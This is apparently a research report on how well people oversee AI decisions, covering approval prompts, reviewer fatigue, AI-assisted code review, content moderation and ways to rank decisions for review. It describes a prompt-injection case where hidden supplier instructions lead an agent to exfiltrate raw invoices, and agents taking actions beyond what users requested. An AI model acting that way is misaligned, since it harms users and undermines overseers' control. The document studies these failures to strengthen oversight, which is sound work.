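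Effort and trust can each affect whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. An organisation can reduce the extra work. If approving a claim takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification, the form encourages approval.

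Even careful checking can increase misplaced trust. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was correct most but not all of the time. In one of their two studies, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In the other, some participants read arguments for both possible answers before they talked to the model. This helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

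A reviewer can also make a good system worse. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability a. A reviewer overturns a share d of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. Review improves accuracy only if

d × (1 − a) > f × a.

When the model is right 75% of the time, as it was on the questions in one of Recchia's studies, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer overturns wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. At 95% accuracy, the ratio has to exceed 19. Reviewers therefore have to become more discriminating as the model improves, even though they have more reason to trust it.

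This may help explain a result that Recchia and colleagues summarise from Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments all date from 2020 to 2023, and the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro's team considered only the later ones. The calculation also gives both kinds of error equal weight. If a wrong approval could wipe a database, a reviewer who lowers average accuracy might still be worth having.

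### Too little information or time

Many approval prompts omit information the reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note then lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

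Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, so the experiment did not test how well people catch rare errors.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
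| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last two screens contained the same facts, but the last one also stated their combined effect, here that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Its advantage over the plain log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, which could be due to chance (the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8). For violations that depended on several earlier steps, the two screens did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

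Better information takes longer to read, and reviewers using the best screen spent about twice as long per request as those with the short description. A fully occupied team would therefore get through about half as many requests. An organisation would probably do better to show the full history for a few consequential actions than for every command.

The problem also occurs outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and classed 31 as involving uninformative approval prompts. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

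*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The screen described each action in plain language. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those that went beyond the request, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

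Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, and many users might welcome that. Excluding that call, the share falls to 32%, which is still high for actions nobody had requested.

These results can be set beside those on rare targets:

| Experiment | Share of items that were harmful or unauthorised | Share of those that people missed or approved |
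|---|---:|---:|
| Image search, Wolfe and colleagues | 50% | 7% |
| Image search with rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues | 1% | 30% |
| Short description, Hossain and colleagues | 50% | 55% |
| Linked history, Hossain and colleagues | 50% | 24% |
| Approval of every action, Yan | 39% | 40% |
| Planted command, Anthropic | One per session | 86% |

The experiments used tasks too different for their effects to be added together. But in Hossain's simplest condition, half of the requests were unsafe and people still approved more than half of those, so the rarity of unsafe requests cannot explain why people missed them. A more precise guardrail, which sends reviewers fewer false alarms, may therefore improve their performance less than expected.

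Another group in Yan's experiment offers some evidence of this. For these 44 people, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions automatically and escalated the other 10, which included all 7 cases of overreach. Participants had fewer decisions to make and spent about 12 seconds on each, yet they approved 46% of the overreach. Giving a person the final say over an automated reviewer can therefore be worse than using the automated reviewer alone. The estimate that Anthropic's testers and auto mode would together stop 89.6% of dangerous commands assumes that nobody can overrule a block.

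### Do agents wear down their overseers?

All these experiments lasted minutes or hours, whereas an employee may review AI decisions for years. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system does by itself, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need to take over in the rare situations where they must. For example, a claims officer who has spent three years only checking AI drafts may no longer be able to assess a difficult file from scratch.

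Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users want the agent to finish the task but are also supposed to stop it when it goes wrong. The agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than anyone can follow, so users rely on rules of thumb, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also practise the work less, so they gradually lose the knowledge needed to spot a mistake.

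Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make later agents harder to oversee, without any developer intending it. Developers often treat user approval as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training on their approvals will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

The paper reports no new experiment, and the evidence for the parts of its argument is uneven. Experiments on automation bias support the claim that people defer too much to a machine in the moment. The claim that attention declines within a session is plausible, and the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is consistent with it, though there are doubts about who was in the later group. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) also mentions a small study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as a task progressed.

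The evidence for lasting harm to the skills of people who oversee agents is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss and critical thinking in other uses of AI, developers' accounts of their own experience, and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. Writing an essay is different from reviewing an agent, and a brain measurement does not show whether someone would miss a dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence and describe the feedback through training as a potential effect.

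A direct test of Bainbridge's argument would take months. Researchers could randomly assign some employees to review AI work and others to do the same work unaided, then give both groups cases with known errors at the start and end. If only the reviewers' detection rate fell, the result would strongly support the argument in this setting.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough when agents keep changing. These points are reasonable but not conclusive, because users might also learn which few actions deserve a close look. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers rotate reviewers between tasks, enforce breaks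 and have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. Working without AI follows most directly from Bainbridge's argument, but it also gives up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

### Interfaces that researchers have tested

The most common remedy is to show reviewers what the agent did, but a better display can make people faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser, with 12 people in each. In the first study, participants used the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong result. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the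 agent had added three items to an online order, although the order contained only two.

The second study compared three summaries. People found the most errors with the one that set out the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of the process. The third study tested a new interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which is too small a difference to draw conclusions from with 12 people. When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (0.85). Many who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

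Explanations have a similar weakness. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI in some experiments and reduced it in others. They helped when checking the AI's output was easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. A reviewer could probably check a refusal easily from a link to the line in the medical file that supports it, but perhaps not from three paragraphs of fluent reasoning.

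Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. It is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which make people think at the moment of decision. The reviewer has to do most of the task unaided, so the method suits a small number of serious decisions. Mitchell and colleagues note that users may also dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

Warnings work better when they interrupt people's work. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 303 people. Participants noticed a problem with a manipulated agent in 8.6% of cases with a notice at the start, 20.0% with a constant reminder and 25.0% with an alert that stopped their work. Even with the alert, participants missed three quarters of the problems, and people may learn to dismiss an alert they see every day.

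To avoid many of the prompts, Yan had 35 people set rules before the simulated day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, compared with about 60% among people who decided on every action individually.

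The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the overreach the assistant asked about. Only 15 of the 148 unauthorised actions that went ahead did so automatically under an "allow" rule. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so the groups may have differed slightly in other ways. Setting rules in advance might still work if people had to choose between "allow" and "never" for the most serious actions. Participants felt about equally in control under all the arrangements, so an organisation relying on user satisfaction would not have noticed the difference in protection.

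## Records, surveys and cases: how review works in practice

Outside experiments, nobody plants errors, so nobody knows how many a reviewer missed. Companies' records contain approval rates, waiting times, comments and later corrections, which are only indirect evidence of how carefully people reviewed.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

When Anthropic first described auto mode, users of Claude Code were approving 93% of its permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through the prompts by reflex.

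That may be true, but the approval rate cannot show it. Let b be the share of prompts that are dangerous, f the share of acceptable prompts that a user refuses, and m the share of dangerous prompts that the user approves. Then

approval rate = (1 − b) × (1 − f) + b × m.

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3% of acceptable prompts, perhaps because they would prefer a different command, a user who catches every dangerous prompt approves 96.90% of all prompts. One who catches only 13.6% of the dangerous prompts, like the paid testers in the previous section, approves 96.99%, and both figures round to 97%. An ideal user, who refuses all the dangerous prompts and no others, would approve 99.9%, so a lower approval rate is not a sign of better review.

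*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people at a bank approve an agent's proposals as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the bank's policy says. It therefore asks for evidence that approval works, including how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. Anthropic's two announcements include rejection rates but no reading times.

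Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that they can review critically, but it doesn't prove that they are careless about commands. A plan contains many choices that a user might dislike without finding any of them dangerous, and rejecting it early saves work. A prompt to run a test interrupts a job the user has already agreed to, and there is usually nothing wrong with running the test.

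The settings that users choose are better evidence, because they show when users have decided not to review at all. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a language interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any program. If both are shares of all active users, as the total suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one broad enough to defeat the purpose of the prompts. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

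These rules also affect the approval rate. A command covered by a standing rule never produces a prompt, so the commands that still do should be less routine on average. Most of the remaining prompts should also go to users who chose to keep them. Both effects would normally lower the approval rate, but it rose. The records are consistent either with users becoming less careful or with newer models proposing fewer commands that anyone would want to refuse.

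### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Experienced users seem to supervise AI agents instead of approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 study. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of turns (the work between one user message and the next) that users interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%.

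Anthropic suggests that new users have little need to interrupt because they check each step first. This is plausible, but people who have completed 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to continue, and they may have trusted it more from the start. Their reasons for interrupting were mostly practical. In 32% of cases they wanted to supply missing context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have stopped one.

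Supervision also becomes harder as turns get longer, because few people will watch a screen throughout a long turn in case they need to stop it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The study also covered agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. For simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of the agents' tool calls involved some human oversight. For complex tasks, such as searching software for unknown security flaws, the share fell to 67%, even though mistakes in these tasks would probably be harder to notice. However, Anthropic could analyse the calls only individually, not as part of longer sequences, so it could not tell whether anyone was following a job as a whole.

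*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations with coding agents, suggests that users actively review the agents' work. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns and pushed back on the agent's response after about 46% of prompts. Overall, they interrupted or objected 50.2% of the time. Most of this review happens after the agent has finished a piece of work, when the user can see whether it does what they wanted.

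People can only object to faults they notice. Users who left all the coding to the agent pushed back about as often as those who shared the work with it, yet their code introduced security vulnerabilities at 3.2 times the rate. Anyone can see that a button doesn't work, but they may not notice that a password field is missing a check.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can examine, comment on and approve before somebody merges them into the shared code. The software records each step, so code review offers some of the most detailed evidence on what happens when AI increases the volume of work.

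In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The number of developers also grew, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which doubled the load on each reviewer.

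The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The total number of pull requests also grew, so the table below converts these percentages into counts for every 100 pull requests the company handled at the start. The counts are approximate because the percentages and the growth in volume are not measured from exactly the same starting period.

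| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number of reviewers had also grown by half, so each one commented on only slightly more. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The company's capacity for detailed review apparently grew with its staff, and almost all pull requests beyond that capacity were approved silently or left to software.

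A reviewer who approves without comment may have read carefully and found nothing wrong, so these figures are ambiguous in the same way as the 97% in Claude Code. Still, if reviewers were reading as closely as before and AI had not greatly reduced the number of faults, one would expect comments to rise with the number of pull requests.

The waiting times fit the queue calculations in an earlier section. The slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from start to finish at the peak in 2025, and then the delay shortened. However, for pull requests that received a written comment from a person, the equivalent figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The company cleared its backlog by sending fewer pull requests to detailed human review, and towards the end of the study it also began approving some automatically.

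### Did quality suffer?

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. The share that reversed an earlier change (a revert) declined slightly, although reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their previous level because developers were producing more overall. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which suggests they were busier but not spending unusual effort on repairs.

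This is encouraging for the company, but reverts are a crude measure. Programmers tend to revert a change when it breaks something quickly and visibly. They are more likely to patch a minor fault found three months later, and a design that makes future work harder may never be reverted. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would miss such problems. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, with no limit on spending on AI tools and many new code repositories.

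*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found a kind of damage that reverts could miss. The study examined 182 open-source projects over 13 months and traced what happened to each added line of code. Programmers later changed or removed AI agents' lines about as often as people's, but the rate at which they did so to correct a fault was 46% higher for the agents' lines. The agents' contributions also introduced more security weaknesses.

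For each increase of ten percentage points in the share of code a project merged without review, maintenance of its agents' code was about 6% higher. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the share without human review rose by 21 points. If the same relationship held there, maintenance would rise by about 13% (1.06^2.1 ≈ 1.13), which would be easy to overlook in monthly revert figures. The relationship may not hold, though, because projects that skip review probably neglect other things too. In Xia and Miller's data, weaker testing and older design problems were also associated with more maintenance, although neither result was statistically significant.

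Xia and Miller also identified AI-written code by the signatures that agents leave, so AI output that a programmer pastes in without saying so counts as human-written. If such code has faults similar to those in the agents' code, the real difference between agents and people is larger than they measured.

### Do reviewers relax with experience?

The company's reviewers had twice as much to do, so we cannot use their records to separate the effects of overload from those of growing trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares the early and late reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last.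 The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time spent waiting, so it is a poor measure of reading time.

Yu and colleagues consider whether approvals rose because reviewers had learned to trust the agents for good reason, because they were under pressure from a backlog, or because approval had become a habit. They favour habit, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also wrote fewer comments. They think reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly.

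This argument depends on using comments to measure how closely reviewers inspect code. Reviewers mostly comment when they find something to improve, so if the agents' code got better, an equally careful reviewer would approve more and comment less. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no independent measure of the quality of the agents' code. They try to separate the effect of experience from that of time statistically, but the two increase together for each reviewer, and the median reviewer contributed only 17 reviews.

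Their comparison with human programmers is more persuasive. The approval rate for pull requests written by people fell over the same months and in many of the same projects, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. But the agents may have improved, which could also explain the difference. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same pattern, but its data overlap with theirs, so it is not independent confirmation. It also reports that reviewers' styles differ too much for any single feature of their comments to track declining attention in everyone.

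Other records point the opposite way. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked at merged pull requests from agents in public projects. The share that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, about the rate for human work. Two of the researchers also worked on the company study, so rivalry between research groups does not explain the disagreement.

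Measured rates of independent review depend on who counts as a reviewer. When a programmer tells an agent to write code and then checks the result, that check could be seen as a review of the agent's work or as an author rereading their own. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that whether these developers are counted as independent reviewers determines whether the rate of independent review for agents' work is above or below the human rate. An organisation that requires "human review" of AI-written code would face the same choice, and its policy ought to specify whether a check by the developer who started the agent is enough.

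The type of project and the agent matter as well. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests produced by a person together with AI closed without any explicit review, and that those from people without responsibility for the code received less scrutiny than those from core members. One would hope for the reverse. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) recorded how quickly projects decided on 33,596 pull requests from five agents:

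| Agent | Merged | Median time to a decision |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | Under 1 hour |
| Devin | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13 hours |

A decision in under an hour leaves a colleague little time to notice and read the request. In some of these cases, the person who started the agent may have merged its work immediately. The differences could also arise because people give the agents different tasks, so the table does not rank the agents by quality.

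### More code for the same attention

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers a longer period, using data from 224 organisations with public AI projects. In the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, people reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests. The rate was still about 80% in mid-2026 for pull requests with no sign of AI. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally.

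Review looks less healthy than those figures suggest when measured by comments per thousand lines of code, which fell to 46% of their 2024 level where there was no sign of AI and to 36% where there was. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code submissions grew to 2.83 times the earlier amount. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. This rough comparison ignores changes in who contributed and which code people reviewed, but it agrees with the finding that reviewers at the software company commented on about three pull requests a month however many arrived.

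Review was much rarer for the busiest accounts. Bodkin and colleagues separated out 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, which generally indicates automation. In the full data, people reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests at the lowest point, compared with about 50% in early 2024. Among projects active throughout, the median was 40%. A company that reported only its average review rate could therefore miss the low rate among the accounts producing the most code.

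Some AI developers describe working with little human review. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a stage of AI adoption in which people manage agents only by exception, and places Anthropic at that stage. These are individual accounts and do not show how much code either company reviews, but they suggest that some engineers now choose which changes to read instead of reading them all.

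### Moderation at scale, and without reviewers

Content moderation involves far more decisions than code review. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit a statement of reasons to a public database when they remove or restrict a user's content. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci counted 353 million statements from eight large social media platforms in the database's first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day (*The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database*, 2023). At 30 seconds per statement, the platforms would need nearly 7,000 people, each reviewing for 30 hours a week.

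That is a large number but not an impossible one for companies of this size. Finding the content is harder, because someone would have to check all the posts that the platforms leave alone. Platforms therefore rely on software to search, and often to decide. Comparisons between platforms are unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues found that many database entries were inconsistent with the platforms' own transparency reports, particularly for X (formerly Twitter).

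In March 2020, because of the covid-19 pandemic, the major platforms sent many of their reviewers home, where privacy and security rules prevented some of them from doing their usual work. YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review, and said it accepted more mistaken removals in order to protect users. It removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, up from 6.1 million in the previous three months.

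The appeals suggest that many of the additional removals were mistakes. YouTube reinstated about 25% of the videos whose owners appealed in the first quarter, and about 50% in the second. However, owners appealed fewer than 3% of the removals. The 50% rate can't be applied to all 11.4 million removals, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. Counting only the reinstated videos would also miss some errors, since some owners with a good case will not have appealed.

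Facebook made the opposite kind of error. It had relied more on people to find and judge posts about suicide and self-harm, and acted on about 911,000 of them in the second quarter of 2020, down from 1.7 million in the first. The number of such posts is unlikely to have halved during a lockdown, so the missing reviewers had presumably been catching posts that the software alone let through.

The effect of removing reviewers is hard to isolate in this episode, because people's behaviour changed in the pandemic and the companies altered their software and priorities at the same time. Reviewers often added little in the experiments in the previous section, but where software was weak, removing them seems to have made the results much worse. How each company had set its software determined whether the errors were wrongful removals or missed harm.

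### Denials in 1.2 seconds

An organisation can also have a formal review step in which reviewers barely examine each case. In March 2023, ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported on PxDx, a system used by the health insurer Cigna. The system compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. It paid claims that matched and sent the others to a company doctor, who could deny them in batches. According to internal documents ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

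At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working 30 hours a week for the two months. A company can therefore save most of its doctors' time by having them sign denials without reading the files. The average time per denial is also much better evidence of whether doctors review the files than an approval rate is, because nobody can open and consider a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, even if the decision is right.

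Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system is simple sorting technology, not AI, and speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the review takes place after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it. These points matter for judging the harm, but a patient whose claim is denied may still get the bill, and whether the software counts as AI doesn't affect whether a doctor reviewed the claim.

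Like Anthropic's exemption for favourable decisions, PxDx required a person only for denials. That requirement does not ensure that the person examines them. A regulator with records of the time spent on each denial would have seen the problem immediately.

The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, read the security reports they received but could not keep up. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of the reports appeared to be worthless AI-written text, and that only about 5% of that year's reports had identified a real vulnerability. Each report took three or four people at least half an hour, and sometimes several hours.

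About 5% of the reports curl received described a real vulnerability, so the team had to read 20 reports to find one. If three people each spent half an hour on every report, that came to 30 hours of work. AI was part of the cause, because a reporter can now produce a convincing document in a minute, and the team has to work out whether the flaw it describes exists. But most of the unsuccessful reports did not look AI-written. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports because they gave people an incentive to send bad ones. Like the submission limits described earlier, this reduced the number of cases without requiring anyone to judge them first, but it also removed the reward for honest researchers.

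### What companies say they check

Detailed records exist for only a few organisations, so evidence about the rest comes from surveys. For its *State of AI* report of March 2025, the consultancy McKinsey asked how much of generative AI's output employees checked before use. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said that employees reviewed all of it, and a similar share said that they reviewed 20% or less.

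The survey dates from July 2024, before most companies had agents, and its respondents described their organisations from memory. A manager may know the policy but not how often staff follow it. Respondents could also interpret the question differently. At the software company above, a manager in 2026 could have honestly said that most code (68%) received human review, that a fifth did if only written comments counted, or that nearly all of it received some review if review by software counted.

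TechTarget cites a 2026 report by Deloitte, another consultancy, in which 74% of companies planned to deploy AI agents within two years but only 21% of respondents said they had a mature model for governing them. The gap may be real, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because companies were reporting future deployment plans alongside their current governance. A company that has no agents yet has little reason to have finished its rules for them. Both McKinsey and Deloitte also sell advice on adopting and governing AI, so they have a commercial interest in finding that clients are unprepared.

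Neither survey asked how long employees spend on a review or how many errors they find. Fern Halper, an industry analyst whom TechTarget interviewed, distinguishes people who are "actively reasoning" about the work from those who look at the output and click to approve it. Both kinds of reviewer could truthfully answer in a survey that they review everything.

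## Choosing which decisions a person sees: methods and trials

An organisation that cannot review every decision properly must choose which ones to leave out. The simplest method is to sort decisions into fixed tiers by how much harm an error would do and whether staff could undo it, as Dayos did with its IT requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends handling low-risk, reversible actions automatically. A person would still see any action that is high-impact, irreversible or new, or that reaches outside the organisation, and any action where the system has low confidence.

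Tiers don't require probability estimates, and an auditor can easily check whether a person approved every payment over the limit. They can also cut the number of approvals considerably. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a prototype in which each application has a written specification listing the actions that need approval. A research assistant made about 17 tool calls per run and requested approval 1.3 times on average, while a supply-chain application made 32 calls and requested approval 9.3 times. A script approved every request, so the prototype doesn't show how human reviewers would cope.

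The weakness of tiers is that every action in a tier gets the same review. If a person must approve every payment above $10,000, the monthly rent to a landlord the organisation has paid for ten years waits in the same queue as a first payment to an overseas account opened last week, while a $9,900 payment to that new account goes through without review. Tiers that classify actions one at a time can also miss a harmful sequence. Luo and Leon-Garcia point out that reading a database may be acceptable by itself but may be a data leak when followed by a message to an outsider.

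### Expected loss averted per minute

Reviewers' time is the scarce resource, so a better rule ranks decisions by how much expected loss a minute of review prevents:

value per minute = p × c × d ÷ t,

where p is the chance that the decision is wrong, c is the cost if the error stands, d is the chance that the reviewer corrects it, and t is the number of minutes the review takes. The table applies the formula to three invented kinds of decision, assuming that reviewers correct 80% of errors (d = 0.8).

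| Decision | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Minutes | Loss averted per review | Loss averted per minute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refund | 2% | $50 | 2 | $0.80 | $0.40 |
| Contract clause | 5% | $2,000 | 20 | $80.00 | $4.00 |
| Account closure | 10% | $300 | 5 | $24.00 | $4.80 |

Reviewers check account closures before contract clauses, although an error in a contract costs nearly seven times as much. This is because a reviewer can check four closures in the time one contract clause takes, and closures are wrong twice as often.

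Suppose the day's work is 300 refunds, 20 contract clauses and 60 closures. Reviewing all of it would take 1,300 minutes, and the team has 600.

| How the team spends its 600 minutes | Expected loss averted |
|---|---:|
| Refunds only | $240 |
| The same share of each kind | $1,514 |
| Contract clauses first, then closures | $2,560 |
| Closures first, then contract clauses | $2,640 |

The correct order is only $80 better than the next-best order, and nearly all of the benefit comes from leaving out the refunds. An organisation can therefore gain from ranking decisions without precise estimates. It mainly needs to recognise the large group of decisions whose review takes time and prevents little loss.

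The formula can also show when review is not worth doing. If a reviewer costs $1 a minute, checking refunds loses 60 cents a minute, even when the reviewer has nothing else to do. If d is the same for every kind of decision, it does not change their order, but it does affect whether review is worth its cost. Reviewers who caught only 13.6% of errors, like the paid testers in Anthropic's study, would prevent about 82 cents in losses a minute on closures, less than the $1 they cost.

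The formula also ignores the harm reviewers do when they overturn correct decisions. If they wrongly changed 1% of the correct refunds, losing $50 each time, the average loss would be $0.49 per refund, more than half of the $0.80 benefit.

Tiers and ranking can work together. A bank could require approval for a few irreversible actions whatever their score, and rank everything else. This protects the bank from a badly estimated p in the cases where a mistake would be worst.

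### From confidence thresholds to learned deferral

To rank individual decisions instead of whole categories, an organisation needs an estimate of p for each case, which usually comes from the model's own confidence. In 1970, C. K. Chow showed that a classifier should decline to answer when its chance of being wrong is greater than r, the cost of declining as a fraction of the cost of an error. If a review costs a tenth as much as a mistake, a model that is 85% sure should hand the case over, because its 15% chance of error is greater than 10%.

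When one kind of error is worse than the other, the same reasoning gives a range of probabilities for human review instead of a single threshold. In the homework tool described earlier, a wrong block counted as a loss of 1 and a wrong release as a loss of 9, so the tool blocked any reply with a harm probability, p, above 0.1. Suppose a teacher can now check a reply for a loss of 0.5 and always judges correctly. Releasing has the lowest expected loss when 9p is below 0.5, or p is below about 0.056. Blocking has the lowest when 1 − p is below 0.5, or p is above 0.5. The teacher should check every reply between those two values, including the one scored at 0.3.

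Assuming that the teacher is always right is a strong assumption. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer", which also accounts for the person's errors during training. For example, a model might have 70% confidence in its answer on each of two insurance claims. One depends on a doctor's handwriting, which a claims officer reads correctly 95% of the time. The other depends on a rare drug interaction, which the officer judges correctly 60% of the time. A confidence threshold would treat both claims the same way, while learned deferral would send the officer only the handwriting claim. If review is free, the best rule is to hand over a case when the person is more likely than the model to be right.

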